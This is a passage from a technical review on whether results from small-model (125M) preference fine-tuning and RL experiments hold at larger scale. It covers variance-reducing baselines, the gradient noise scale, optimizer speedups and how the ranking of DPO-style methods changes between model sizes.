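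Anyone who compares the effect of label noise across model sizes also has to keep the training method constant. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites work in which LoRA and similar techniques were more robust to label noise than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20 to 60%, apparently because they train few weights, which can memorize less. Researchers commonly train all the weights of a 125M model but use LoRA on a large one to save memory. The large model could then seem more robust to wrong labels only because most of its weights were frozen.

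## Do gains from variance reduction survive at larger scale?

Wrong labels are one of several reasons a training gradient varies randomly between batches. Many training methods are designed to reduce this variation, and researchers can easily measure the reduction on a small model. Whether the reduction still helps a large model depends mostly on how large the variation is relative to the average gradient. That ratio can rise or fall as models grow, so a gain at 125 million parameters may shrink, disappear or increase at larger scale.

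### Where the scatter comes from

In reinforcement learning, the gradient at each step depends on which prompts are in the batch, which responses the policy happens to sample, and any random errors in their scores. For $n$ prompts with $m$ responses each, the variance of the batch gradient (added up over all parameters) is

$$\frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{response}}}{nm}$$

$V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variation in the average gradient from one prompt to another. $V_{\text{response}}$ is the variation between responses to the same prompt, including random errors in their scores.

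The baselines described below reduce only $V_{\text{response}}$. If $V_{\text{response}}$ is four times $V_{\text{prompt}}$ and the policy samples four responses per prompt, the two terms contribute equally to the total variance, so halving $V_{\text{response}}$ lowers the total by only a quarter. In ordinary DPO, the dataset fixes the responses in advance, so the policy samples nothing and there is no sampling variance for a baseline to remove. A result about baselines in reinforcement learning therefore doesn't apply to DPO, even at the same model size.

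### How baselines work

Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, in 1992. With a baseline $b(x)$, its gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $J$ is the average reward. The vector $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes response $y$ more probable, and the number in front of it sets how far to go. Suppose two responses score 10 and 11. Without a baseline, training pushes both probabilities up, one slightly more than the other, and relies on many samples to cancel the part they share. With a baseline of 10.5, it pushes the first down and the second up.

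Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average gradient. The probabilities of all responses add up to one, so $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses. It still averages to zero when multiplied by the baseline, because the baseline doesn't depend on the response. This product is a simple example of a control variate, a quantity with a known average that researchers subtract from an estimate because the two tend to vary together.

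The usual choice is the average reward for the prompt, which the researcher has to estimate. PPO trains a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict it. A cheaper option is the running average of all rewards so far. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $k$ responses to each prompt and compares each one with the average of the others:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

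Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the estimate unbiased. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), now a common method for training on mathematics and code, subtracts the average of all $k$ rewards instead. This only multiplies the gradient by $(k-1)/k$. But GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how much weight each prompt gets.

An average of a few rewards is noisy. If the length and direction of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ are unrelated to the reward, RLOO with $k$ responses per prompt has $k/(k-1)$ times the response variance it would have with the exact average. The variance doubles with two responses and rises by 14% with eight.

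### When lower variance speeds up training

Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI worked out in 2018 how much a reduction in scatter is worth. Let $G$ be the exact gradient, $S$ the variance of single-example gradients and $B$ the batch size. In a simplified version of their argument, the loss curves equally in every direction, with curvature $h$. A step of size $\eta$ then changes the loss on average by

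$$-\eta\,|G|^2 + \frac{h\eta^2}{2}\Big(|G|^2 + \frac{S}{B}\Big)$$

The first term is the progress from moving in the right direction. The second is the cost of overshooting, and scatter makes it larger. Choosing the best $\eta$ gives

$$\text{progress per step} = \frac{|G|^2}{2h}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{S}{|G|^2}$$

$B_{\text{noise}}$ is the gradient noise scale, the batch size at which noise in the gradient halves the progress per step. The table shows how much a method gains by halving the variance.

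| $B_{\text{noise}}/B$ | Progress, as a share of the noiseless maximum | Speedup from halving the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.67 |
| 20 | 5% | 1.91 |

The same method can therefore almost double training speed or hardly affect it. Halving the variance is equivalent to doubling the batch size, so a team that can use a larger batch may not need the method.

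These speedups require raising the learning rate. The best learning rate is also proportional to $1/(1+B_{\text{noise}}/B)$, so when $B_{\text{noise}}/B$ is 4 and the variance halves, the best learning rate rises by a factor of 1.67. Keeping the old learning rate gives a speedup of only 1.4 instead of 1.67. Comparing two methods at the same learning rate can therefore understate the benefit of lower variance.

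To measure the ratio, a researcher can split a batch into $m$ smaller ones and compare their gradients $g_i$ with the overall average $\bar g$. The variance of $\bar g$ is about

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|g_i - \bar g|^2$$

Scatter makes $\bar g$ longer on average, so the estimate of $|G|^2$ is $|\bar g|^2 - \hat V$, and $B_{\text{noise}}/B$ is $\hat V/(|\bar g|^2 - \hat V)$. For example, if $|\bar g|^2$ is 5 and $\hat V$ is 4, the ratio is $4/(5 - 4) = 4$. The measurement needs gradients from a few batches rather than a full training run, but it becomes unreliable when $\hat V$ is nearly as large as $|\bar g|^2$.

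McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale grows as the loss falls during training, and that it depends on model size mainly because larger models reach a lower loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve for language-model pretraining in which the critical batch size, a close relative of the noise scale, is proportional to the loss raised to a power of about −4.8. On this curve, a fall in loss from 3.5 to 2.5 nats per token makes the critical batch size five times as large, whatever the model's size. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that the critical batch size in pretraining grew mainly with the amount of data and hardly at all with model size.

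Based on these results, a production model should have a larger noise scale than a 125M model because its loss is lower. But developers also train large models with larger batches, and the speedup depends on the ratio of noise scale to batch size. The relationship between loss and noise scale may also be different in preference fine-tuning, where the gradient comes from rewards or labels rather than from the next word of a text.

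### How the benefit changes with the model's ability

Suppose that a response earns a reward of 1 if it passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails, and that the policy passes with probability $p$. Suppose also that $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ has the same average squared length $\ell$ for passing and failing responses. Without a baseline, the average squared length of the gradient from one response is $p\,\ell$. With a baseline equal to $p$, it is

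$$\big[p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2\big]\,\ell = p(1-p)\,\ell$$

The baseline therefore removes a share $p$ of the gradient's mean squared length, where $p$ is the model's pass rate. This share is 2% for a weak model that passes 2% of the time and 80% for a strong model that passes 80% of the time. The shares are approximately right for the variance too, because the variance is the mean squared length minus the squared length of the average gradient, which is usually small for single responses. On such a task, researchers experimenting with a 125M model could conclude that baselines are useless.

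This trend depends on how researchers define the reward. If a failure earns −1 instead of 0, the average squared length without a baseline is $\ell$ at every pass rate, and the exact baseline removes a share $(2p-1)^2$. The weak model now gains more than the strong one, 92% compared with 36%, though only the reward's zero point and units have changed. A reward model trained on preference pairs has an arbitrary zero point, so the share of variance that a baseline removes means little unless researchers also report the average reward.

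Almost nobody trains without any baseline now, so a comparison between two baselines is more informative. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, start from the fact that the RLOO average is noisy when there are few responses per prompt. They combine it with the average reward over the other prompts in the batch, which is less noisy but not specific to the prompt. The batch average gets a weight of

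$$w = \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{v}{s+v}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the leave-one-out average, $s$ is the variance of true average rewards across prompts, and $n$ is the number of prompts. This is a version of James–Stein shrinkage, a statistical result from 1961 about estimating many averages at once. The weight is large when each prompt has few responses or when all prompts are about equally hard.

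Suppose a moderately able model's pass rates average 50% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 30 points. With a large batch and gradients unrelated to reward, as before, shrinkage would remove 32% of RLOO's response variance with two responses per prompt, 9% with four, and less than 1% with sixteen. A weak model's pass rates might average about 2%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Shrinkage would then remove 24% with four responses, because pass rates differ so little between prompts that the batch average is a good baseline for all of them.

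A small-model test on a hard pass-or-fail task can understate the value of having a baseline and overstate the value of shrinking it. Both errors come from the pass rate, and giving the small model an easier task would reduce them. This is possible for many skills, but the small and large models would then face different tasks.

### Does strong pretraining make variance reduction needless?

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that PPO solves a problem that fine-tuned language models mostly don't have. PPO was developed for policies that start from random weights, where a noisy update can be destructive. After pretraining and SFT, a language model gives nearly all of its probability to a few tokens at each step, so Ahmadian and colleagues expect few dangerously noisy updates.

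PPO's second network predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. PPO can use this prediction in place of the actual reward, which lowers the variance of the gradient but biases it whenever the prediction is wrong. The setting $\lambda$ controls this trade-off, from 0, where PPO relies on the prediction as much as possible, to 1, where it uses the actual reward.

Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama-7B on the HH dialogue dataset with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, the setting with no bias and the most variance, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. They also removed PPO's clipping, which limits the size of an update, and performance improved slightly. Clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss on average.

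They then compared complete methods, using GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives win rates against reference responses for summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and for dialogue (HH). The policy gradient in the fourth row is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
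| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with a learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

PPO's biased form of variance reduction did worse than simpler methods in all three columns, but this doesn't show that variance no longer matters. RLOO also reduces variance, without adding bias, and with four responses per prompt it beat the running-average baseline by 6 to 9 points. Part of that lead may come from using more responses per prompt rather than from its baseline. PPO's very low score with Llama may overstate its usual disadvantage, since its responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses.

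All of these policies had about 7 billion parameters, so the experiments don't test how the benefit changes with size. The argument does imply that biased variance reduction is more useful in smaller models, because a 125M model is a weaker starting point and spreads its probability over more tokens. The method might therefore help a 125M model but harm a larger one, in which case researchers relying on a small study would choose the wrong method.

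However, a concentrated policy can also have a large noise scale, because its average gradient shrinks along with the gradient's variance. For example, a policy might have one parameter, the log-odds of choosing a good response (reward 1) over a bad one (reward 0). With a baseline equal to the probability $p$ of the good response, the average gradient is $p(1-p)$ and its variance is $p(1-p)\,[1-4p(1-p)]$. As $p$ rises from 90% to 99%, the variance falls from 0.058 to 0.0095, and the updates become smaller and safer. But noise makes up a larger share of each update, and the noise scale rises from 7 samples to 97.

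### Unbiased baselines in models of up to 8 billion parameters

Ahmadian and colleagues' objection to bias doesn't apply to unbiased baselines, and several later papers propose better ones. These papers report final scores, which is more useful than reporting variance alone, but most of them also change something other than the baseline.

The average reward is the exact baseline only if gradients are equally long for all responses. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, use the baseline that minimizes the variance without this assumption:

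$$b^*(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)|^2\; r(x,y)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)|^2\big]}$$

The baseline gives more weight to responses with long gradients because errors in the baseline add more scatter for those responses. Computing every response's gradient separately takes too much compute, so Hao and colleagues assume that a gradient's squared length is proportional to the number of tokens in the response, and they weight each reward by that number. If two correct responses with a reward of 1 have 1,000 tokens each and two wrong ones with a reward of 0 have 3,000 each, the baseline is 0.25 instead of the plain average of 0.5. Under the same assumption, this lowers the average squared length of the gradient by a quarter.

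They fine-tuned a 7B model on mathematics problems, sampling eight responses to each. Single-attempt accuracy was 95.10% with GRPO and 95.26% with their method on MATH-500, 67.96% and 68.50% on AIME 2024, and 50.21% and 50.00% on AIME 2025. With 16 attempts per problem, the share of AIME 2025 problems solved at least once was four points higher with their method, which is about one extra problem on a 30-problem exam. Their method also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which could account for some of these differences.

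Zeng and colleagues compared their shrinkage baseline with RLOO on models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the four runs for which they report gradient variance during training, shrinkage lowered it by 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1%. These runs differ in task as well as model, so the figures don't show how the reduction changes with model size. Shrinkage also raised final scores in every comparison, by a relative 2% to 6% on mathematics and 5% to 15% on logic puzzles.

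One experiment tested shrinkage on the same task at two model sizes. After 600 training steps on geometry questions with diagrams, shrinkage improved test accuracy over RLOO by a relative 4.4% at 3 billion parameters and 3.8% at 7 billion. The test set has only 601 questions, so the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance. The benefit persisted when model size roughly doubled, but these results don't show whether it increases or decreases with size.

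The experiment closest to preference fine-tuning used an 8B reward model to train a 3B Llama model. With shrinkage instead of RLOO, the win rate rose from 55.3% to 56.7% on Arena-Hard, from 5.6% to 7.4% on a harder version of the benchmark, and from 20.2% to 23.4% on creative writing. These gains are useful, but they come from one policy size and one reward model.

With their smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the ranking of the older baselines depended on how many responses were sampled per prompt. They trained the model on school mathematics with two, four or eight responses per prompt and averaged the results over five random seeds. Shrinkage scored 55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9%, while the best competing baseline in each case scored 54.8%, 56.5% and 58.3%. The best competitor wasn't always the same one. Baselines that average over the whole batch did relatively well with two responses, and those that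 average over a single prompt did better with eight.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) samples only one response per prompt. Its baseline is a running estimate $\hat v$ of each prompt's pass rate, updated after every response by $\hat v \leftarrow \hat v + \eta\,(r - \hat v)$. The update rate $\eta$ is higher when the policy has changed a lot since the prompt was last sampled. Because every response in the batch belongs to a different prompt, this also reduces the scatter between prompts, which RLOO can't do.

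It also avoids wasting prompts, a problem in GRPO that depends strongly on the policy's ability. If all the responses to a prompt get the same reward, GRPO subtracts that reward from each and learns nothing from the prompt. With eight responses per prompt, this happens to about 85% of prompts at a 2% pass rate and 17% at an 80% pass rate. An experiment with a very small model on a hard task would therefore make GRPO look worse than it is for a more capable model.

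With Qwen3-8B, Xu and Ding's method scored 3.4 points higher than GRPO on average over five difficult mathematics benchmarks. They also changed how rewards were normalized and sampled uncertain prompts more often, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the baseline. Their method also saves time because, unlike GRPO, it doesn't have to wait for the slowest response in each group. In a simulation of tasks with very uneven running times, removing this wait multiplied throughput by 4.35. This could matter a great deal in production training, but an experiment in which a 125M model writes short film reviews wouldn't reveal it.

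### Variance and final quality on a GPT-2 policy

*Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, October 2026) has unusually detailed variance measurements at the 125M scale. Re and colleagues look for better estimates of quantities such as the KL divergence between a policy and its reference. The usual method is to sample responses from the policy and average $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over them. But the policy computes probabilities for all possible next tokens whenever it samples one, so Re and colleagues replace the sampled token's log ratio with the average over all the tokens the policy could have chosen. This removes the variance from the choice of each token, but not from the different contexts that earlier choices lead to.

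The difference $D$ between the usual estimate and the new one has an average of zero, so it can serve as a control variate. A researcher can subtract any multiple $\alpha D$ from the usual estimate $\hat\theta$ without bias. The best multiple and the remaining variance are

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta, D)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta - \alpha^* D) = (1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)$$

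where $\rho$ is the correlation between $\hat\theta$ and $D$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the new estimate itself.

The new estimate can have higher variance than the usual one. Suppose a policy generates "ax" or "bx" with equal probability, while the reference generates each with probability one quarter and "bz" the rest of the time. Both of the policy's strings are twice as probable under the policy as under the reference, so the usual estimate has zero variance. The new estimate uses token-by-token averages, which depend on whether the string starts with "a" or "b", so it varies. Re and colleagues use this example to refute a published theorem that the new estimate never has higher variance.

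The small policy was a GPT-2 model trained with DPO for 938 steps on 5,000 reviews to write positive film reviews. The gradient of the KL divergence was then measured at saved checkpoints, using 512 prompts and 20 responses to each. The new gradient estimate had 35% of the variance of the usual one at step 50 and 92% at step 938. Averaging over the whole run, or reporting only an early checkpoint, would hide how quickly the advantage shrank. These figures come from a single training run.

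Lower variance at these checkpoints doesn't show that the method would produce a better policy. Ordinary DPO produced the checkpoints, and the comparison measures only how precisely each method estimates the gradient there. DPO doesn't use this gradient, but it would matter in a method like PPO that includes a KL penalty, where it is one part of the total gradient. If the KL penalty contributed 10% of the variance and its noise were independent of the rest, removing 65% of that part would lower the total variance by 6.5%. When $B_{\text{noise}}/B$ is 4, that would give a speedup of about 5%.

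Re and colleagues also estimated the KL divergence itself for larger models. The table gives the variance of the new estimate as a share of the usual estimate's variance, for responses of up to 256 tokens.

| Policy | Reference | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 after DPO | GPT-2 before DPO | 86% |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 77% |
| Gemma-2 9B after further preference training | Original Gemma-2 9B | 32% |
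| Gemma-2 9B after one more round | The previous round | 6 to 11% |

The improvement across the first three rows does not show that the method improves with scale, because the same 9B model goes from 32% to 11% or less in the last row, where the reference is different. The policy in that row is much closer to its reference, and across individual prompts, a smaller KL divergence also went with a larger reduction in variance. This fits the GPT-2 run, in which the policy moved away from its reference as training went on. The distance between policy and reference probably predicts the reduction in variance better than the number of parameters does, and a small experiment could vary that distance deliberately.

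Lower variance may speed up training without making the final policy any better. The policy may go through the same rise and fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured, only in fewer steps. If so, a comparison after a fixed number of steps will favour the lower-variance method when both policies are still short of the peak, and count against it when both have passed the peak. Comparing the best true reward that each method reaches would show whether lower variance improves the policy or only speeds up training.

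### A parallel from pretraining

Pretraining offers a better test of scale because researchers have repeated the same comparison at several model sizes. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared ten optimizers (rules that turn gradients into parameter updates) with AdamW, the standard one, on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It measured each alternative's speedup as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the alternative used.

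The fastest alternatives to AdamW, such as Muon and Soap, multiply the gradient by matrices instead of rescaling each parameter separately. Their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at about 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to their AdamW and Muon runs and predict that a 7B model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter would do slightly worse with Muon than with AdamW. The decline is measured, but this prediction extrapolates well beyond their data. A 125M study would have correctly found that these optimizers are faster but greatly overstated their speedup at larger scale.

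Wen and colleagues class three optimizers as variance reducers, separately from the matrix-based ones. The three include NAdamW, which uses a look-ahead form of momentum, and MARS, which corrects each gradient using its change since the previous step. These optimizers gave a small but clear improvement over AdamW at most sizes up to 520 million parameters, though they lagged slightly in the smallest experiment. At 1.2 billion parameters, NAdamW still had a speedup of about 1.1 times over AdamW, and the matrix-based optimizers Muon and Soap, which had larger gains in smaller models, no longer had a significant advantage over NAdamW.

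The speedup that remained at 1.2 billion parameters did not translate into better benchmark scores. With the longest training, on 193 billion tokens, the average score over ten benchmarks was 67.15 for AdamW, 66.70 for NAdamW and 66.98 for Muon, even though NAdamW and Muon had reached a lower loss than AdamW.

MARS's developers claimed a twofold speedup. Wen and colleagues attribute most such claims to poorly tuned baselines. In a widely copied recipe for a 100M model, changing only AdamW's learning rate doubled its speed, a larger gain than any new optimizer achieved over a well-tuned AdamW. They didn't include MARS in the 1.2B runs. At 520M parameters, the largest size at which they tested it, MARS was slower than the matrix-based optimizers.

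In a 2025 benchmark of optimizers by Andrei Semenov and colleagues, by contrast, MARS beat Muon. The models in their most carefully tuned experiments were about the same size as Wen and colleagues' smallest, but the batches were much smaller, at 20,000 and 100,000 tokens compared with at least 400,000. Wen and colleagues suggest that this explains most of the disagreement, because variance reduction helps most when noise dominates the gradient. Their explanation is consistent with the noise-scale formula. If the noise scale were 400,000 tokens, halving the variance would speed up training by a factor of 1.91 with batches of 20,000 tokens, 1.67 with 100,000 and 1.33 with 400,000. However, Wen and colleagues call their investigation initial, and the two groups also tuned Muon differently.

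Semenov and colleagues found nearly the same ranking of optimizers at 124 and 210 million parameters. This suggests their experiments are reliable, but the larger model is only 1.7 times the size of the smaller one. If the decline in speedup from 1.4 to 1.1 in Wen and colleagues' results were spread evenly over the logarithm of model size, a 1.7-fold increase in size would lower the speedup by only about 0.07. The ranking could easily stay the same between 124 and 210 million parameters and still change before 1.2 billion.

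## Does the best method at small scale stay the best at large scale?

Researchers can check whether a ranking of methods holds for larger models by using every method to train models of several sizes, but few have done so for preference methods. In the most direct attempt, the ranking almost completely reversed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but other things changed along with model size.

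### Five methods at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight training methods on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All the methods used the same software framework (OXRL), optimizer and learning rate. The task was GSM8K, which has 7,473 school math word problems for training and 1,319 for testing.

Five of the methods learned from a fixed dataset. SFT imitated the written solutions that come with GSM8K, while DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO learned from solutions a model had generated. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses. KTO needs only single responses marked good or bad. SimPO drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. The remaining three methods were versions of GRPO,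 in which the model samples new solutions during training.

The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, with each method's rank in brackets. Strict matching accepts an answer only in the required format, while flexible matching looks for a number anywhere in the response.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.16 | 75.82 | not reported |
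| SFT | 54.36 (1) | 76.42 (5) | 80.29 (5) |
| IPO | 52.24 (2) | 81.35 (3) | 83.09 (2) |
| KTO | 51.15 (3) | 80.21 (4) | 82.49 (3) |
| DPO | 49.08 (4) | 83.85 (2) | 84.99 (1) |
| SimPO | 38.67 (5) | 85.82 (1) | 80.97 (4) |

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every pair of methods and counts the pairs that keep their order ($C$) and the pairs that reverse ($D$). For $n$ methods,

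$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

$\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Under strict matching, every pair of methods except IPO and KTO reverses order between 1.5B and 7B. That is nine of the ten pairs, so $\tau$ is −0.8. With only five methods, a $\tau$ this low would still occur about 4% of the time if the 7B order were random.

The results from the smaller models didn't suggest this would happen. $\tau$ between the rankings at 0.5B and 1.5B was about 0.5, and SimPO was clearly last at both sizes. At 3B, where Li didn't run IPO, SFT was again first and SimPO last. A team that had tested all three sizes would have had good reason to drop SimPO.

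### How far to trust the reversal

SGRPO, a version of GRPO, did best at 1.5B, solving 58.0% of the problems. Li ran it only on the two smallest models because each run needed two GPUs, so there is no 7B result for it. The study therefore can't show whether the best method at small scale stays the best, but it does show how the five methods ranked below SGRPO did at 7B.

Scoring accounts for part of the reversal. With flexible matching at both sizes, six pairs reverse and four keep their order, so $\tau$ rises to −0.2. Among the four preference methods alone, $\tau$ rises from −0.67 under strict matching to +0.33 under flexible matching. SimPO falls from first place at the smaller size to fourth at 7B.

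Both matching rules can reject correct answers. Li used a common evaluation program whose flexible rule takes the last number in the response, so a model that marks the right answer and then keeps writing can pass the strict test and fail the flexible one. SimPO's strict score is 4.9 points higher than its flexible score. Li attributes this to excellent formatting, but the model may often have kept writing after its answer. Strict matching misses correct answers that lack the required marker, which lowered SFT's strict score by 3.9 points. Ranking the methods by the higher of their two scores gives the same order as strict matching, but SimPO's lead over DPO shrinks to 0.8 points, or 11 problems.

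At 3B, whether SFT helped depends on the scoring rule. The untrained model scored 10.69% under strict matching and 62.93% under flexible matching, so it usually found the answer but failed to format it correctly. After SFT, the strict score rose to 18.04%, while the flexible score fell to 44.28%. DPO's strict score jumped from 16% at 3B to 84% at 7B. Li attributes this jump to scale, but a large part of it must come from formatting.

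The 7B runs also used LoRA, while most of the smaller runs trained all the model's weights. To separate the effect of LoRA from the effect of size, Li ran SFT, DPO and SimPO both ways at 3B and found little difference. But no 7B run trained all the weights, so the comparison can't show whether LoRA matters more in a larger model. The comparison may also not have worked as intended. At 3B, SimPO solved 91 problems both with and without LoRA, and SFT solved 238 both with LoRA and in its original run without it. Two exact matches would be a strange coincidence between procedures that train different weights.

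Another doubt is whether model size was the only thing that changed between Li's runs. Li lists about 12 minutes for an SFT run at 3B and 330 minutes at 7B, which is 27 times as long for a model little more than twice the size. A slower setup could explain this, but so could more training steps for the 7B models. The preference data may have changed too. Li says that the pairs came from "model self-play", which could mean that each model learned from its own solutions. In that case the 7B model had better pairs than the 1.5B model, while SFT used the same written solutions at every size.

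Because of a bug that Li found and reported, the 7B scores have no usable measure of chance variation. The component of PyTorch, the training library, that shuffles the training examples uses seed 0 unless a program sets another, and OXRL never did. Runs with different seeds therefore saw the same examples in the same order and produced identical models. DPO at 1.5B scored 51.18% three times. Li fixed the bug and repeated the five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. DPO's average fell to 49.08% and SimPO's from 43.44% to 38.67%, but the methods' ranking didn't change. At 3B, two DPO runs differed by four points. Li didn't repeat the 7B runs, and the zero variation listed for several of them only means that the same training happened twice.

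Suppose each score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of two points, about what Li found for DPO at 3B. If one method is truly one point better than another at both sizes, running each method once at each size will give opposite rankings 46% of the time. If it is five points better, this will happen only 7% of the time. Most of the gaps between the preference methods at 7B are small enough to be due to chance.

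SFT's fall in the ranking is the result least weakened by these objections. SFT was first at 1.5B and last at 7B under both scoring rules. DPO trailed SFT by 5 to 6 points at 1.5B and led it by 5 to 7 points at 7B. SimPO's rise is probably real too, since it was more than 10 points behind DPO at 1.5B and at least level with it at 7B. It is less certain that model size caused either change, given the differences in training. The study is also a single-author preprint on one model family, so an independent replication would be valuable.

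### Twenty versions of DPO

Li's other main result suggests that many rankings of preference losses aren't worth applying to a larger model, because the differences are too small. Li trained plain DPO and 19 alternatives, most of them modified DPO losses, at 1.5B parameters with five seeds each. Even if none of the 19 differed from plain DPO, testing each against it at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive on average. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and gives 0.26%.

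No alternative beat DPO by this standard. ORPO, which combines SFT and preference learning in one loss, came closest, scoring 53.9% to DPO's 49.8% (p = 0.013). Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse.

However, the experiment could have missed a real gain. Li says that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point improvement, but this can't be right, because DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If both methods vary that much, then with five seeds each and a significance threshold of 0.26%, the true gain would have to be seven or eight points for an 80% chance of detection. ORPO's four-point gain could easily be real. Twelve of the 20 methods also reached identical final losses with all five seeds, apparently because of the same bug, so the effective number of runs may be smaller. The result is still useful because it rules out very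 large gains with default settings, which papers sometimes claim.

The differences between methods also depended heavily on the task. At 1.5B, Li tested the GSM8K-trained models on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems. The spread between SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and SGRPO was 19.3 points on GSM8K but 0.54 points on MATH. Each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the differences are too small to rank the methods, although Li describes the rankings as inverted, with SimPO rising from last to second. On three tests of general reasoning, the spread was 0.47 points with IPO included.

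### Other comparisons of methods

One comparison does start at 125 million parameters. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, tested their method on OPT models of 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_w\mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l\mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds} = \frac{P}{1-P}$$

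$P$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a response, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preference term. ORPO needs no reference model or separate SFT stage. The table shows its win rate against three alternatives, judged by a 1.3B reward model. The first three columns show results for HH-RLHF, and the last shows results for UltraFeedback.

| Policy | Against SFT | Against PPO | Against DPO | Against DPO, UltraFeedback |
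|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 84.0 | 66.1 | 41.7 | 48.8 |
| OPT-350M | 82.7 | 79.4 | 49.4 | 50.5 |
| OPT-1.3B | 78.0 | 65.9 | 70.9 | 57.8 |

ORPO beat SFT and PPO by wide margins at every size. On both datasets, it lost to DPO at 125M, roughly matched it at 350M and beat it at 1.3B. A team with only a 125M model would have correctly concluded that ORPO beats SFT, but would have abandoned ORPO because DPO did better at that size.

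Extending this trend to larger models would also have been a mistake. *SimPO* (2024), the paper that introduced that method, compared ORPO with DPO in four setups with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In all four, ORPO's win rate was 0.4 to 11.8 points lower than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares responses. The trend in the OPT results may therefore have come partly from DPO's settings working less well as the models grew. Hong and colleagues also applied SFT and DPO to Llama-2-7B but couldn't evaluate the outputs, which suggests that their DPO recipe failed there.

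Careful tuning removes many of these differences. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared DPO with seven related losses, using Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion. They gave ORPO a separate SFT stage and a $\beta$ parameter like DPO's. In their main experiments they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. After this tuning, the alternatives performed about as well as DPO or worse.

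Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the choice between a pairwise and a pointwise loss mattered most. A pairwise loss depends on the difference between the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's separately. The choice of score, such as DPO's ratio to a reference or ORPO's odds, mattered much less. A small study is therefore more likely to find a difference that holds at larger scale if it compares a pairwise loss with a pointwise one than if it compares two pairwise losses.

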